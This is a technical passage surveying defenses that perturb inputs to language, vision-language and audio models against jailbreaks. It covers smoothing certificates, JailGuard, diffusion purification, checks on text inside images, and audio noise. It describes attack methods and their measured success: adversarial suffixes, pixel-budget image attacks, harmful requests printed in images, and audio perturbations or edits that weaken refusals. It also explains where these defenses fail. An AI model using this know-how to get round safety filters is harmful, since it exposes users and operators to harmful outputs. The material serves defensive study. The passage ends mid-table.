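For images, a guarantee can cover every attack within a stated distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. The defense makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed (Gaussian) noise to every color value in each copy, and runs a classifier on them. The smoothed score p is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy a particular label, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

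If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, its new score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. To find d, square the change to each color value, add the squares and take the square root. A label with a majority keeps it as long as the bound stays above 1/2, so the certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose color values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the score is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and multiplying it by σ gives a radius of about 0.58.

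A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 16 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness moves the image a distance of (16/255) × √150,528, or about 24, which is roughly 42 times the certified radius of 0.58. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.58 changes each value by only about 0.4 of a brightness step.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same score. But certifying a radius of 24 at a score of 0.99 would take a σ of more than 10, over ten times the range from black to full brightness. No classifier could recognize anything in an image with that much noise.

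### Packing a knapsack for text

Chen and colleagues derive similar guarantees for text by treating the proof as a knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of fixed capacity in the best order. They use only one fact about the safety filter, its smoothed score p on the original harmful request. Many filters could have that score, so they find the one that would do worst on the attacked prompt.

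1. List every text that the random changes could produce. Each text has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the attacked prompt.
2. The flagged texts' probabilities under the original prompt must add up to p. This is the capacity of the knapsack.
3. Sort the texts by the ratio of the attacked-prompt probability to the original-prompt probability. Pack those with the lowest ratios first, because flagging them helps least against the attack. If the last text doesn't fit, take a fraction of it.
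4. Add up the packed texts' probabilities under the attacked prompt. Every filter with score p gives the attacked prompt at least this score. If the total reaches the filter's decision threshold, the guarantee holds.

Suppose the defense replaces each token with a random other token 10% of the time, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the filter's score is 0.99. The attacker changes one token. In 90% of the randomized copies of the original prompt, that position still holds the original token. The attacked prompt almost never produces such texts, so they go into the knapsack first and add almost nothing to the attacked prompt's score. The remaining 0.09 of capacity goes to texts with some third token in that position, which are equally likely to come from either prompt. The attacked prompt's score could therefore be as low as 0.09. If the attacker changes two tokens, the guaranteed score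 is practically zero.

The same procedure gives both the Gaussian formula and the masking bound described earlier, which counts only the copies that hide every changed token. For an image, the ratio depends only on how far a noisy copy lies along the line from the original image to the attacked one, so the worst filter flags everything on one side of a flat boundary.

Text is much harder to certify than images because noisy copies of two similar prompts overlap far less than noisy copies of two similar images. With 10% masking, copies of two prompts that differ in three tokens match only if the mask hides all three, which happens on average once in a thousand copies.

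A stronger guarantee would need information beyond the filter's score, such as a limit on how sharply the filter's output can change. Chen and colleagues also give a version for filters that output only yes or no. It can be tighter, but the computation it requires grows too fast for use on language models.

### The radii for text

Besides masking, Chen and colleagues tested random replacement on the same 50 AdvBench requests. They replaced 10% of tokens, had a second model repair the text, and then ran a safety filter on the result. With GPT-4o as the filter, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens, nearly the same as with masking. It was 1.54 with Llama 3 8B and 1.02 with Vicuna 7B.

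They also applied the method to SmoothLLM's character swaps, without assuming any value of k. The average certified radius was 3.84 characters with GPT-4o and 3.16 with Llama 3. The certificates cover every change within their radius, but these average radii are shorter than many words. They apply to a filter that reads the altered copies, not to the answers SmoothLLM returns.

When the attacker could change only the tokens after the first ten, the average radius for Llama 3 with random replacement was 6.41 tokens, close to the masking result. The defense appended 20 copies of a padding string and altered 25% of everything after the tenth token. This radius is measured in replaced tokens within that region, not in the length of a suffix that an attacker could append. The GCG suffixes in the attack tests had 20 tokens. None of these guarantees covers insertions or deletions. Erase-and-check's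 guarantee is easier to interpret for suffixes because it covers any suffix up to a chosen length.

A larger certified radius isn't always better, because these guarantees, like erase-and-check's, also cover changes that make a request harmless. If "How do I build a bomb?" has a radius of one word, the filter must also flag "How do I build a shed?"

This may have happened when Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to repair masked text. The average radius rose to 2.76 tokens, but they had estimated by hand that the requests could lose only 2.12 tokens before the harmful meaning might disappear. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even when the attacker has changed the words that made it harmful. Their instructions to the repair model include an example that restores "Write a [MASK] on [MASK] to make a bomb" to a request for a tutorial. A user whose harmless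 request resembles a harmful one could therefore be refused because of words the repair model supplied.

### The decision threshold

All these text radii depend on the near-zero threshold of 0.000046. Chen and colleagues chose this value by running the filter on a set of benign MT-Bench prompts, with 100,000 altered copies of each. If the filter flags none of a prompt's copies, its true flag rate for that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence.

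A defense that refused none of MT-Bench's 80 prompts could still have a false refusal rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues state that their result doesn't show that the false refusal rate is zero in general.

Borderline requests are much more exposed to false flags than ordinary ones. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" has eight tokens if each word and the question mark count as one. With 10% masking, about 4.8% of copies have only "shelter" masked. If the filter flags those copies, the prompt's score is about 1,000 times the threshold.

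Chen and colleagues tried to limit such errors by telling the filter to label unclear text as safe. They also rejected Llama 3 Guard, a purpose-built safety filter, because it had a higher false positive rate than their prompted models. These choices help, but they can't remove the conflict, because the guaranteed score falls so fast with each changed token that only a very low threshold gives a useful radius.

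### Why the guarantees cover filters and not answers

In principle, the same mathematics could certify a model's answers. The smoothed score would then be the probability that the model gives a safe answer to a randomly altered prompt, as decided by a perfect judge.

The resulting guarantee would be too weak to use for answers. With 25% masking and two changed tokens, even a perfect original score guarantees only that 0.25², or about 6%, of answers would be safe, so up to 94% could be harmful. The guarantee is still useful for a filter, because at least 6% of altered copies of a harmful request get flagged, and an operator can decide that 6% is enough to reject the prompt.

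Chen and colleagues consider a third option, certifying that the model's first word isn't "sure", the opening many automated attacks aim for. But the guarantee would have to keep the probability of "sure" extremely low, and an attacker could aim for a different opening.

Certifying a filter doesn't certify the whole system either. Like erase-and-check's guarantee, the filter's guarantee doesn't cover role-plays and requests that the filter would miss anyway, and it doesn't limit what the model writes in response to them.

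### How many copies a certificate needs

The formulas use the true smoothed score, which a defense can only estimate from a limited number of random copies. A valid certificate must therefore use a lower confidence bound instead of the observed share. If all n copies get the same label, the bound at 99% confidence is 0.01^(1/n).

Ten safe votes out of ten therefore support a score of only 63%. If the true value were 63%, a new vote over ten copies would be safe about 88% of the time, counting ties as safe. Ten copies may be enough to run SmoothLLM but are far too few to certify much about a single prompt.

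The table shows the best case, in which every copy agrees. The image column uses Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 and a majority vote. The text column uses 10% masking and the threshold of 0.000046.

| Copies | Score supported at 99% confidence | Image radius | Text radius, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.1% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 0.42 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.54% | 0.65 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 99.954% | 0.83 | 3 |
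| 100,000 | 99.9954% | 0.98 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99954% | 1.11 | 4 |

The image radius grows slowly with the number of copies. Even with a million copies, it would be less than a twentieth of the distance of 24 in the earlier example.

Chen and colleagues' full set of certification tests used a million copies of each prompt and took about two weeks on eight data-center GPUs, even though it covered only 50 prompts per configuration. When they recalculated the masking results with fewer copies, the average radius across three filters stayed at 1.64 tokens with 100,000 copies but fell to 1.39 with 10,000.

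An operator can do these calculations in advance for a set of known harmful requests. But the certificate is for a filter that applies the threshold to a prompt's true score, and estimating that score on live traffic also takes many copies. If a filter checks only 100 copies of a prompt, it will usually flag none of them, even when the true score is ten times the threshold. Using fewer copies in deployment than in the certification tests could therefore let through attacks that the certificate appears to cover.

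The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately. If 50 certificates each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 40%. This matters little for an average radius, but it matters if someone claims that all 50 requests are secure.

### Text and images together

Many models accept an image and a text prompt together, and an attacker can change both. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't cover attacks that change both at once. Suppose a permitted change to the image could lower a filter's score from 0.9 to 0.6, and a permitted change to the text could do the same. Either change alone leaves the score above 0.5, but the two together may not.

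Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint guarantee for images and text in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. Their defense adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the text. The proof again finds the worst filter by sorting noisy inputs, here by the ratio of their likelihoods under the attacked and original versions. The image noise makes this easier to compute because the ratios vary continuously, so the text no longer produces large groups of ties. For each text limit, the calculation reduces to solving one equation with one unknown.

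The test used LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images with text, and 400 hateful memes. The filter labeled each meme's image and text safe when it saw them separately, but unsafe when it saw them together. The table covers 100 of these memes, each selected because at least one method could certify it. The text column shows the average certified limit on tokens appended to the prompt.

| Certificate | Average image radius | Average text limit, in tokens |
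|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76, with one appended token | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee lowers the average limits only slightly here, but the selection makes these averages look better than they would for all 400 memes. If the attacker can instead replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average text limit falls from 1.02 tokens with text-only smoothing to 0.33 with the joint method.

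Most of the image radius comes from the decision threshold. Delattre and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.000046 as Chen and colleagues. For a general threshold τ, the Gaussian radius is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

At τ = 0.000046, the second term adds 3.91σ. The figures in the table appear to come from tests with σ = 1.0, so an image with a radius of 3.99 would have a radius of only 0.08 under a majority vote.

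They also used only 10,000 noisy copies of each input. If the filter flags none of 10,000 copies of a harmless meme, an operator can be 99% confident only that the meme's score is below 0.00046, ten times the threshold. The operator would need about 100,000 copies to be confident that the meme should pass. With 10,000 copies, computing the full joint certificate already took about 500 seconds per input, versus 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees.

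### Cheaper certificates

Most inputs to a deployed system are not attacks, so running thousands of copies of each one is wasteful. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the computationally heavy certificate with a quick test, such as checking whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cutoff. They set the cutoff using a sample of unlabeled inputs like those the system will receive.

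On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per image certified 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14. The quick test used 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label, and 56.1% of images passed. A combined version ran the full certificate only on images that failed the quick test, and it covered 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs each.

The quick test is faster because its guarantee is weaker. An ordinary certificate covers each approved input separately, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The quick test guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will both pass the test and have a label that an attacker has changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that this average may not hold for a particular input or group of inputs.

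The guarantee covers only the average error, which is a serious limitation for a safety filter. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, the quick test could wrongly approve every jailbreak and still have an average error of only 0.1%. An operator could make the average cover only attacks by setting the cutoff using harmful requests alone. But the guarantee also requires the original versions of future requests to come from the same distribution as that sample, which may not hold because attackers choose what to ask for.

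## Adding noise to images and cleaning them

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. A network called a vision encoder turns each image into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text. An operator can alter the image before it reaches the encoder, much as the defenses above alter a prompt.

The color values in an image can change by tiny amounts, whereas a token can only be swapped for a different one. An attacker with access to a model's internals can calculate which way to nudge each value, and repeat this until the picture steers the model toward a harmful answer. Papers give the size of such an attack as a budget, the largest change allowed to any color value. A budget of 16/255 allows changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. A defense can also change each value by a few steps without altering what the picture shows.

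An image can also contain a harmful request as readable text, which small pixel changes don't remove. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested attack images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. The images relied on visible text and scenes, and neither pixel randomness nor compressed file size reliably distinguished them from harmless pictures.

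### Compression, blur and noise

The defenses that take the least compute are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression discards fine variation that people hardly see, which is the kind faint attacks use. Blurring averages neighboring pixels, shrinking an image merges them, and random noise can mask the attacker's pattern.

Compression works well against very faint attacks but quickly fails as they get stronger. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, tested a trainable form of JPEG compression on LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match captions written by people. On clean images, compression lowered the score only slightly, from 115.5 to 113.3. An attack with a budget of 2/255 cut the undefended score to 4.0, and compression restored it to 106.4.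 With compression, the score was 77.2 at 4/255 and 5.0 at 16/255. These attacks aimed to produce wrong captions, and the researchers didn't test compression against jailbreaks. The image jailbreaks described below had budgets of 16/255 to 64/255, and compression barely helped with captions at 16/255.

Random noise is the basis of the Gaussian certificate, whose radius is far smaller than most attacks, and of SmoothGuard, a defense covered below with the audio methods. But noise can weaken a model's safety. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested harmless images with added Gaussian noise in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*. The noise had a standard deviation of about 25 brightness steps. They paired the images with 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic text, and counted the responses that an automated scorer rated above 0.5 for any kind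 of toxicity. They also ran MM-Vet, a benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers to questions about pictures.

| Model | Toxic responses, clean image | Toxic responses, noisy image | MM-Vet, clean | MM-Vet, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 50.5% | 57.2% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 57.7% | 60.1% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 34.8% | 44.1% | 26.7% | 24.0% |

Even without an attack, noise made these models' responses more toxic and their answers less accurate. Four newer models showed the same pattern. With noise of 30 brightness steps, the toxicity rate rose by 7.6 points on InternVL2.5, 5.6 on Ivy-VLM, 2.5 on Qwen2.5-VL and 1.0 on Llama 3.2 Vision. The smallest increase may be due to chance, since MiniGPT-4's rate on clean images varied by about 1.6 points between runs. At 70 steps, the rates rose by 3.1 to 12.1 points.

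Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of noisy images in training. If they are right, safety training covers only clean images. Text models have a similar weakness, in that they are worse at refusing oddly tokenized requests because they were trained on normally tokenized ones.

RealToxicityPrompts is only loosely a test of jailbreaks. With a clean image, the models produced toxic text in a third to more than half of cases, so the test mostly measures how readily a model continues an offensive sentence. It doesn't show whether noise makes a model more likely to explain how to build a bomb.

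### Comparing the answers to altered copies

JailGuard uses simple transformations to detect attacks rather than to remove them. For an image, it works as follows:

1. It makes eight copies of the image and alters each in a randomly chosen way: blur (45% of the time), rotation by up to 180 degrees (34%), or a reduction in the number of color levels (21%).
2. The model responds to the user's prompt once with each copy.
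3. JailGuard turns the responses into vectors and calculates how similar each response is to all eight. Scaled to add up to 1, these similarities form a profile Q for each response.
4. It compares every pair of profiles and flags the input if any difference reaches 0.025.

The difference between profiles i and j is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(i, j) = Σ Q_i(k) log(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k)), summed over the eight responses k.

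JailGuard flags an input if all eight responses contain refusal phrases, regardless of how much the responses diverge. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so without this rule the input could go unflagged because of low divergence.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MiniGPT-4 with 400 attacks and 600 benign inputs. JailGuard caught 88.25% of the attacks, and 74.0% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. That means it flagged 353 attacks and mistakenly flagged 124 benign inputs, about one in five. One unusual response among the eight is enough to trigger a flag, and open-ended requests such as "describe this picture" can draw varied responses even when they are benign.

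JailGuard may perform worse on new inputs than reported, because the researchers chose the mix of alterations and the threshold using 70% of their dataset, then reported results for the whole dataset. Single alterations caught between 72.5% and 80.0% of attacks, so much of the mix's advantage over them may come from that tuning. JailGuard also runs the model eight times per image, although its accuracy didn't fall much with four runs.

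### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Image generators use one to turn pure noise into a picture. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the canonical diffusion defense for images. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean a picture in two stages.

It first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise ε:

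x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

Here t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α(t) falls from 1 to nearly 0. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, going back from t to 0. It was trained on ordinary pictures, so it replaces what the noise hid with plausible detail. An attacker's pattern mostly doesn't come back, because it isn't part of an ordinary picture.

The defense removes more as t increases. With a standard noise schedule, t = 0.02 adds noise of about 10 brightness steps, t = 0.075 about 32, and t = 0.15 about 59. Part of the attack survives if t is too small, but if t is too large, the noise destroys details of the original image and the diffusion model has to invent replacements.

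Fu and colleagues measured the effects of too much and too little noise using captions from LLaVA 1.5. Against attacks of 2/255 and 4/255, DiffPure scored about 6 CIDEr points higher at t = 0.02 than at t = 0.075, because the larger setting damaged the picture more than necessary. Against an 8/255 attack designed with the defense in mind, t = 0.02 scored 6.5 points lower than t = 0.075. An operator has to choose a setting without knowing which attack is coming, and most images contain no attack.

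### DiffPure-VLM

Wang and colleagues tried DiffPure on MiniGPT-4 with images optimized to draw toxic text. These are the shares of toxic responses:

| Attack budget | No cleaning | DiffPure, t = 0.05 | DiffPure, t = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 45.5% | 42.3% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 44.5% | 44.1% |

Cleaning removed a large part of the attack's effect, but most of the rates stayed well above the 34.8% for a clean image and close to the 44.1% for a harmless image with added noise. The researchers found that the remaining differences between the cleaned images and the originals looked roughly like Gaussian noise. In their account, DiffPure at low settings turns an attack into random noise rather than removing it completely, and the model also handles random noise badly.

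They therefore trained the models to tolerate noise. Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 4,467 general questions and instructions and 2,000 safety examples. In half of the safety examples, the picture matches the harmful request. The other half come from a text-only safety set, and some of these are paired with random photographs because attack images often have nothing to do with the request. During training, 70% of images received noise of about 3 to 38 brightness steps. The training mainly adjusted the vision encoder and took about three hours on one data-center GPU.

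DiffPure-VLM combines a model trained this way with DiffPure. The next table shows the retrained models' toxicity rates under attacks of 32/255, with cleaning at t = 0.05. The last column gives MM-Vet scores on clean images before and after retraining.

| Retrained model | Clean image | Attacked | Attacked, then cleaned | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% | 59.9% → 56.2% |
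| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% | 33.0% → 30.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% | 26.7% → 26.9% |

Retraining alone didn't stop the attacks, but retraining and cleaning together brought toxicity close to the rate for clean images. Some of the improvement came from more safety training, which lowered InternVL2's rate on clean images from 50.5% to 29.9%. The noise in the training images probably helped too. Added noise raised InternVL2's toxicity rate by 12.2 points after training on VLGuard, an older safety dataset, but by 4.6 points after the researchers' own training. Training on VLGuard also lowered InternVL2's MM-Vet score from 59.9% to 42.9%.

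DiffPure stopped more attacks than JailGuard on LLaVA with the new training, where attacks succeeded 43.9% of the time with DiffPure and 48.9% with JailGuard. On LLaVA trained with VLGuard, the two defenses were nearly tied, at 51.1% and 52.1%.

The effect on ordinary users is only partly known. Wang and colleagues report MM-Vet scores for clean and noisy images but not for images cleaned by DiffPure, which the model would receive in the full system. The approach also requires retraining, so an operator can't use it with a closed model.

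### DiffCAP and choosing the noise level per image

DiffCAP, the defense that Fu and colleagues propose, tries to avoid a fixed noise level. It adds noise to the image in small steps and uses a vision encoder to turn each version into a vector. When two consecutive vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops adding noise and has a diffusion model clean the result. The idea is that noise easily destroys an attack's effect on the encoder, so the vectors change quickly while this happens and then settle.

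To set the threshold, the researchers added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups' similarity scores were statistically indistinguishable. They used the clean images' average score at that point as the threshold.

The attacks in the paper's main tests try to make a model miscaption a picture or answer a question about it incorrectly, not to jailbreak it. The table shows LLaVA 1.5's results on clean images and under attacks of 4/255. The general questions come from VQAv2, and the questions about writing in photographs, such as signs and labels, come from TextVQA.

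| Defense | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | General questions, clean | General questions, attacked | Questions about writing, clean | Questions about writing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Compression | 113.3 | 77.2 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

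DiffCAP removed nearly all of the attack's effect, with scores almost the same for attacked and unattacked images. It improved captions slightly but lowered accuracy on questions about writing in images by about a quarter, while DiffPure lowered it by more than two-fifths. DiffCAP was also faster, taking about 1.1 seconds per image compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

The stopping rule isn't fully automatic. Fu and colleagues set a minimum noise level of t = 0.04 by hand for attacks stronger than 4/255, but an operator wouldn't know when to do this. Applying the minimum to every image would presumably be worse for ordinary users.

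The DiffCAP paper also proves that enough noise restores a classifier's original label, but the theorem doesn't explain these results. It relies on the Gaussian certificate and assumes that the classifier still favors the correct label when noise is added to the clean image. Suppose an attack shifts every color value in a 224-by-224 image by 2/255, and the classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies of the clean image. The certificate then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 times the range from black to full brightness. No classifier could be 99% accurate with that much noise, and DiffCAP usually stops with less than a tenth as much.

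In the paper's only jailbreak test, the researchers gave MiniGPT-4 a set of 40 harmful prompts, each with an image, and counted the responses that broke usage policies. The model gave 16 such responses with a clean image, 24 with an attack image (perturbation size 16/255), and 14 after DiffCAP cleaned the attack image. DiffCAP appears to have undone the attack, although 40 prompts are too few for a precise estimate. The model still answered more than a third of the harmful requests, because cleaning an image can at best return a model to its usual behavior. The researchers leave full jailbreak benchmarking to future work.

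### CoDefend and training the cleaner on attacks

DiffPure and DiffCAP use diffusion models that were not trained on attacks. *CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains its cleaner on pairs of attacked and clean images. It takes an image-editing model that follows written instructions and trains it to remove adversarial noise on request while preserving detail. A separate language model, Llama 2 7B, writes a short protective text that goes before the user's question.

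CoDefend's tests also measure wrong answers rather than harmful ones, even though the paper names jailbreaks as a motivation. Some of the attacks try to make a model produce a caption the attacker chose. On BLIP-2, an older open model, one such attack succeeded every time without a defense and never with either CoDefend or DiffPure, but CoDefend preserved more of the picture. When the researchers trained CoDefend on 80% of their attacked images and tested it on the rest, BLIP-2 correctly answered 65.6% of questions about pictures altered by this attack, compared with 46.9% with DiffPure.

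The protective text is less reliable than the cleaner. For one attack that CoDefend hadn't seen in training, cleaning alone raised BLIP's accuracy on questions from 50.4% to 58.8%, and adding the text lowered it back to 50.4%. An operator might do better without the text when the attack is unfamiliar.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on clean images with a score for how similar captions are in meaning.

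| Defense | BLIP | BLIP-2 | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DiffPure | 83.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| CoDefend | 88.8 | 87.8 | 91.1 |

CoDefend lowered caption scores by 4% to 6%, compared with 10% to 17% for DiffPure. These figures can't be compared directly with DiffCAP's, because the two papers use different caption scores and neither tests the other's method. DiffCAP is easier to adopt because it needs no training on attacks. It also reports a jailbreak result and measures how cleaning affects answers to questions about text in clean images, while CoDefend does neither.

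No published work appears to test DiffPure-VLM, DiffCAP or CoDefend against jailbreaks on models released in 2026. The most recent models in the three papers date from late 2024 and early 2025, and Wang and colleagues used those only to test the effect of noise. Newer models may tolerate noise better, or refuse more harmful requests regardless of the image, so these results are a poor guide to how much cleaning would help them.

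### Harmful text in a picture

Cleaning relies on the attack being separate from the picture's content, so it doesn't remove a harmful request printed in large letters. The letters survive moderate noise, and a good cleaner restores them along with the rest of the picture.

*FigStep* (2023) introduced an attack that puts harmful text in images and tested it against noise with a standard deviation of 100 brightness steps, enough to visibly degrade the image. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM, and it stayed at 92% on LLaVA. The papers on DiffPure-VLM, DiffCAP and CoDefend report no tests on harmful text in images. Purification usually adds less noise than *FigStep* used and then removes it, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

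JailGuard did better because some of its alterations make text hard to read. Half of the 400 attack images it was tested on contained written words that completed a harmful request. JailGuard must have caught at least 153 of these 200, even if it caught all the others. A model that reads upside-down or blurred text more easily than MiniGPT-4 would probably respond more consistently to the altered images, making the attack harder to detect.

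A more direct approach is to find the text in an image and blur it. *Dyslexify* (2025) tested this as a baseline against misleading words placed on photographs to fool an image classifier. Blurring worked better than the paper's own method, and accuracy on pictures without added text stayed within 0.3 points of the original. But classifying an object seldom requires reading, whereas an assistant that blurs all writing can't translate a menu or explain a letter from a landlord.

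Another option is to keep the text and check it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, had the vision-language model copy out any text in the image and passed the copy to a safety filter. Text-only filters had blocked none of the harmful requests hidden in images, because the requests never reached them. With the copied text, they blocked 67% to 90%. The number of benign requests they also blocked depended heavily on the filter. On Qwen2.5-VL, copying raised the share of attacks that LlamaGuard-3 blocked by 70 percentage points and the share of benign requests by 9. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points. The benign requests came from a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, so everyday users would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

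This method and purification cover different attacks. Copying out text does not protect against invisible changes to pixels, which *Blind, Not Weak* excludes from its scope. An operator worried about both kinds of attack would have to run both defenses and accept the drawbacks of each.

### Small print, charts and medical images

Cleaning is likely to do the most harm when an answer depends on a few pixels. The clearest evidence is that DiffCAP left captions intact but lost about a quarter of the correct answers on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in images. A caption can describe a street scene correctly even if every sign in it is illegible, so caption scores, CoDefend's only measure of harm to clean images, barely measure damage to small print.

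Noise alone has a similar but broader effect. On MM-Vet, it lowered InternVL2's score for reading text from 71.9% to 66.8%, for spatial questions from 69.7% to 61.1%, and for math from 65.4% to 53.5%. The math part has only about 26 questions, so the math drop amounts to roughly three answers. MiniGPT-4's score for reading text rose from 13.5% to 16.9%, but the model could hardly read text even without noise.

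Resizing adds to the damage. The diffusion model in DiffPure-VLM works on 256-by-256-pixel images, so the defense shrinks larger pictures before cleaning them and enlarges them afterward. At that size, a photograph of a full letter-size page would have about 23 pixels per inch, and lowercase letters in 12-point type would be about two pixels high, too small to read. Enlarging the image wouldn't bring them back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that resizing may introduce artifacts and suggest more advanced diffusion models for real use.

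None of these papers measures the effect of cleaning on charts or medical images separately. Cleaning should make charts harder to read because they depend on thin lines, small labels and exact positions. Medical images carry a further risk because the cleaner fills gaps with what it has learned from ordinary photographs, so it could smooth away a small abnormality in an X-ray or add a detail that was never there. Fu and colleagues suggest recalibrating DiffCAP's threshold for medical or satellite images, but they tested recalibration on handwritten digits, ordinary photographs and sketches. A different threshold also wouldn't change what DiffCAP's diffusion model has learned to generate.

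These errors would not show up in a false refusal rate. If cleaning turns a blurred 3 on a medicine label into an 8, the model gives the wrong dose in a normal, confident answer, and the user has no sign that the defense changed the picture.

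## Adding noise to audio and filtering it

Some language models process recorded speech directly, without first transcribing it. An attacker can steer such a model toward a harmful answer by adding a faint signal to the recording. A defense can try to destroy this signal, or add another that makes the model more likely to refuse.

### From sound wave to language model

Most of these models process a recording in four stages:

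1. The recording starts as a waveform, a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that traces the sound's vibrations.
2. The system converts the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy each frequency band has at each moment.
3. An audio encoder, often OpenAI's Whisper, turns the grid into vectors.
4. The language model processes these vectors along with any written text and produces a response.

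Other models turn sound into discrete audio tokens. *JALMBench* (2025), a test of 12 audio models, found that safety training carries over from text to speech better in models that use these tokens and are trained on mixed audio and text.

An input-perturbation defense changes the waveform or the spectrogram. Feng and colleagues distinguish purification from "defensive activation", which adds a signal to trigger the model's own safety behavior.

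### White noise

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested a simple form of purification. They added white noise, a steady random hiss, to the waveform and ran the model once, without a vote. They expected the noise to drown out the attacker's carefully tuned signal without disrupting the encoder.

Decibels (dB) express how loud the speech is relative to the noise:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 log₁₀(speech energy / noise energy)

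The noise has a millionth of the speech's energy at 60 dB and a thousandth at 30 dB. The attack signals averaged 62 to 68 dB on the same scale, so even the faintest noise tested had more energy than a typical attack.

The recordings came from 15 American English speakers reading 180 harmful questions. The models were built in-house from two open language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral. The table shows attack success rates and the share of 100 benign spoken questions that got a helpful answer.

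| Model | Attack success, no noise | 60 dB | 30 dB | Helpful answers, no noise | 60 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| Mistral, extra safety training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 81% | 73% | 69% |

These figures, from the paper's appendix, show helpfulness losses of 7 to 12 points, though the main text describes the effect as insignificant. The test's 100 questions are too few to measure each loss precisely, and fainter noise wasn't clearly better for Mistral, but all six scores fell.

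Random noise can also weaken refusals, as it did with images. Peri and colleagues took 158 harmful recordings that SpeechGPT, an older public model, had handled safely, and tried three noisy versions of each. SpeechGPT gave a harmful answer to at least one noisy version of about a fifth of the recordings. For the researchers' in-house models, the figure was between 0.3% and 7.3%.

Feng and colleagues attacked models with ordinary sound edits, including noise, MP3 compression, resampling, echo and speed changes. Trying 20 versions of each harmful request raised the success rate from 7.1% to 22.3%. The models were set to choose their words without randomness, so the extra successes came from the edits. A defense that adds noise once would do much less damage than an attacker's 20 attempts, but it could still turn some refusals into harmful answers.

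### Noise reduction and compression

Removing noise may work better than adding it. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024. The paper tested transcription on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings with an easier and a harder test set. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Another model scored, on a scale of 1 to 10, the answers to benign questions.

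| Defense | Attacks stopped | Word errors, easier set | Word errors, harder set | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
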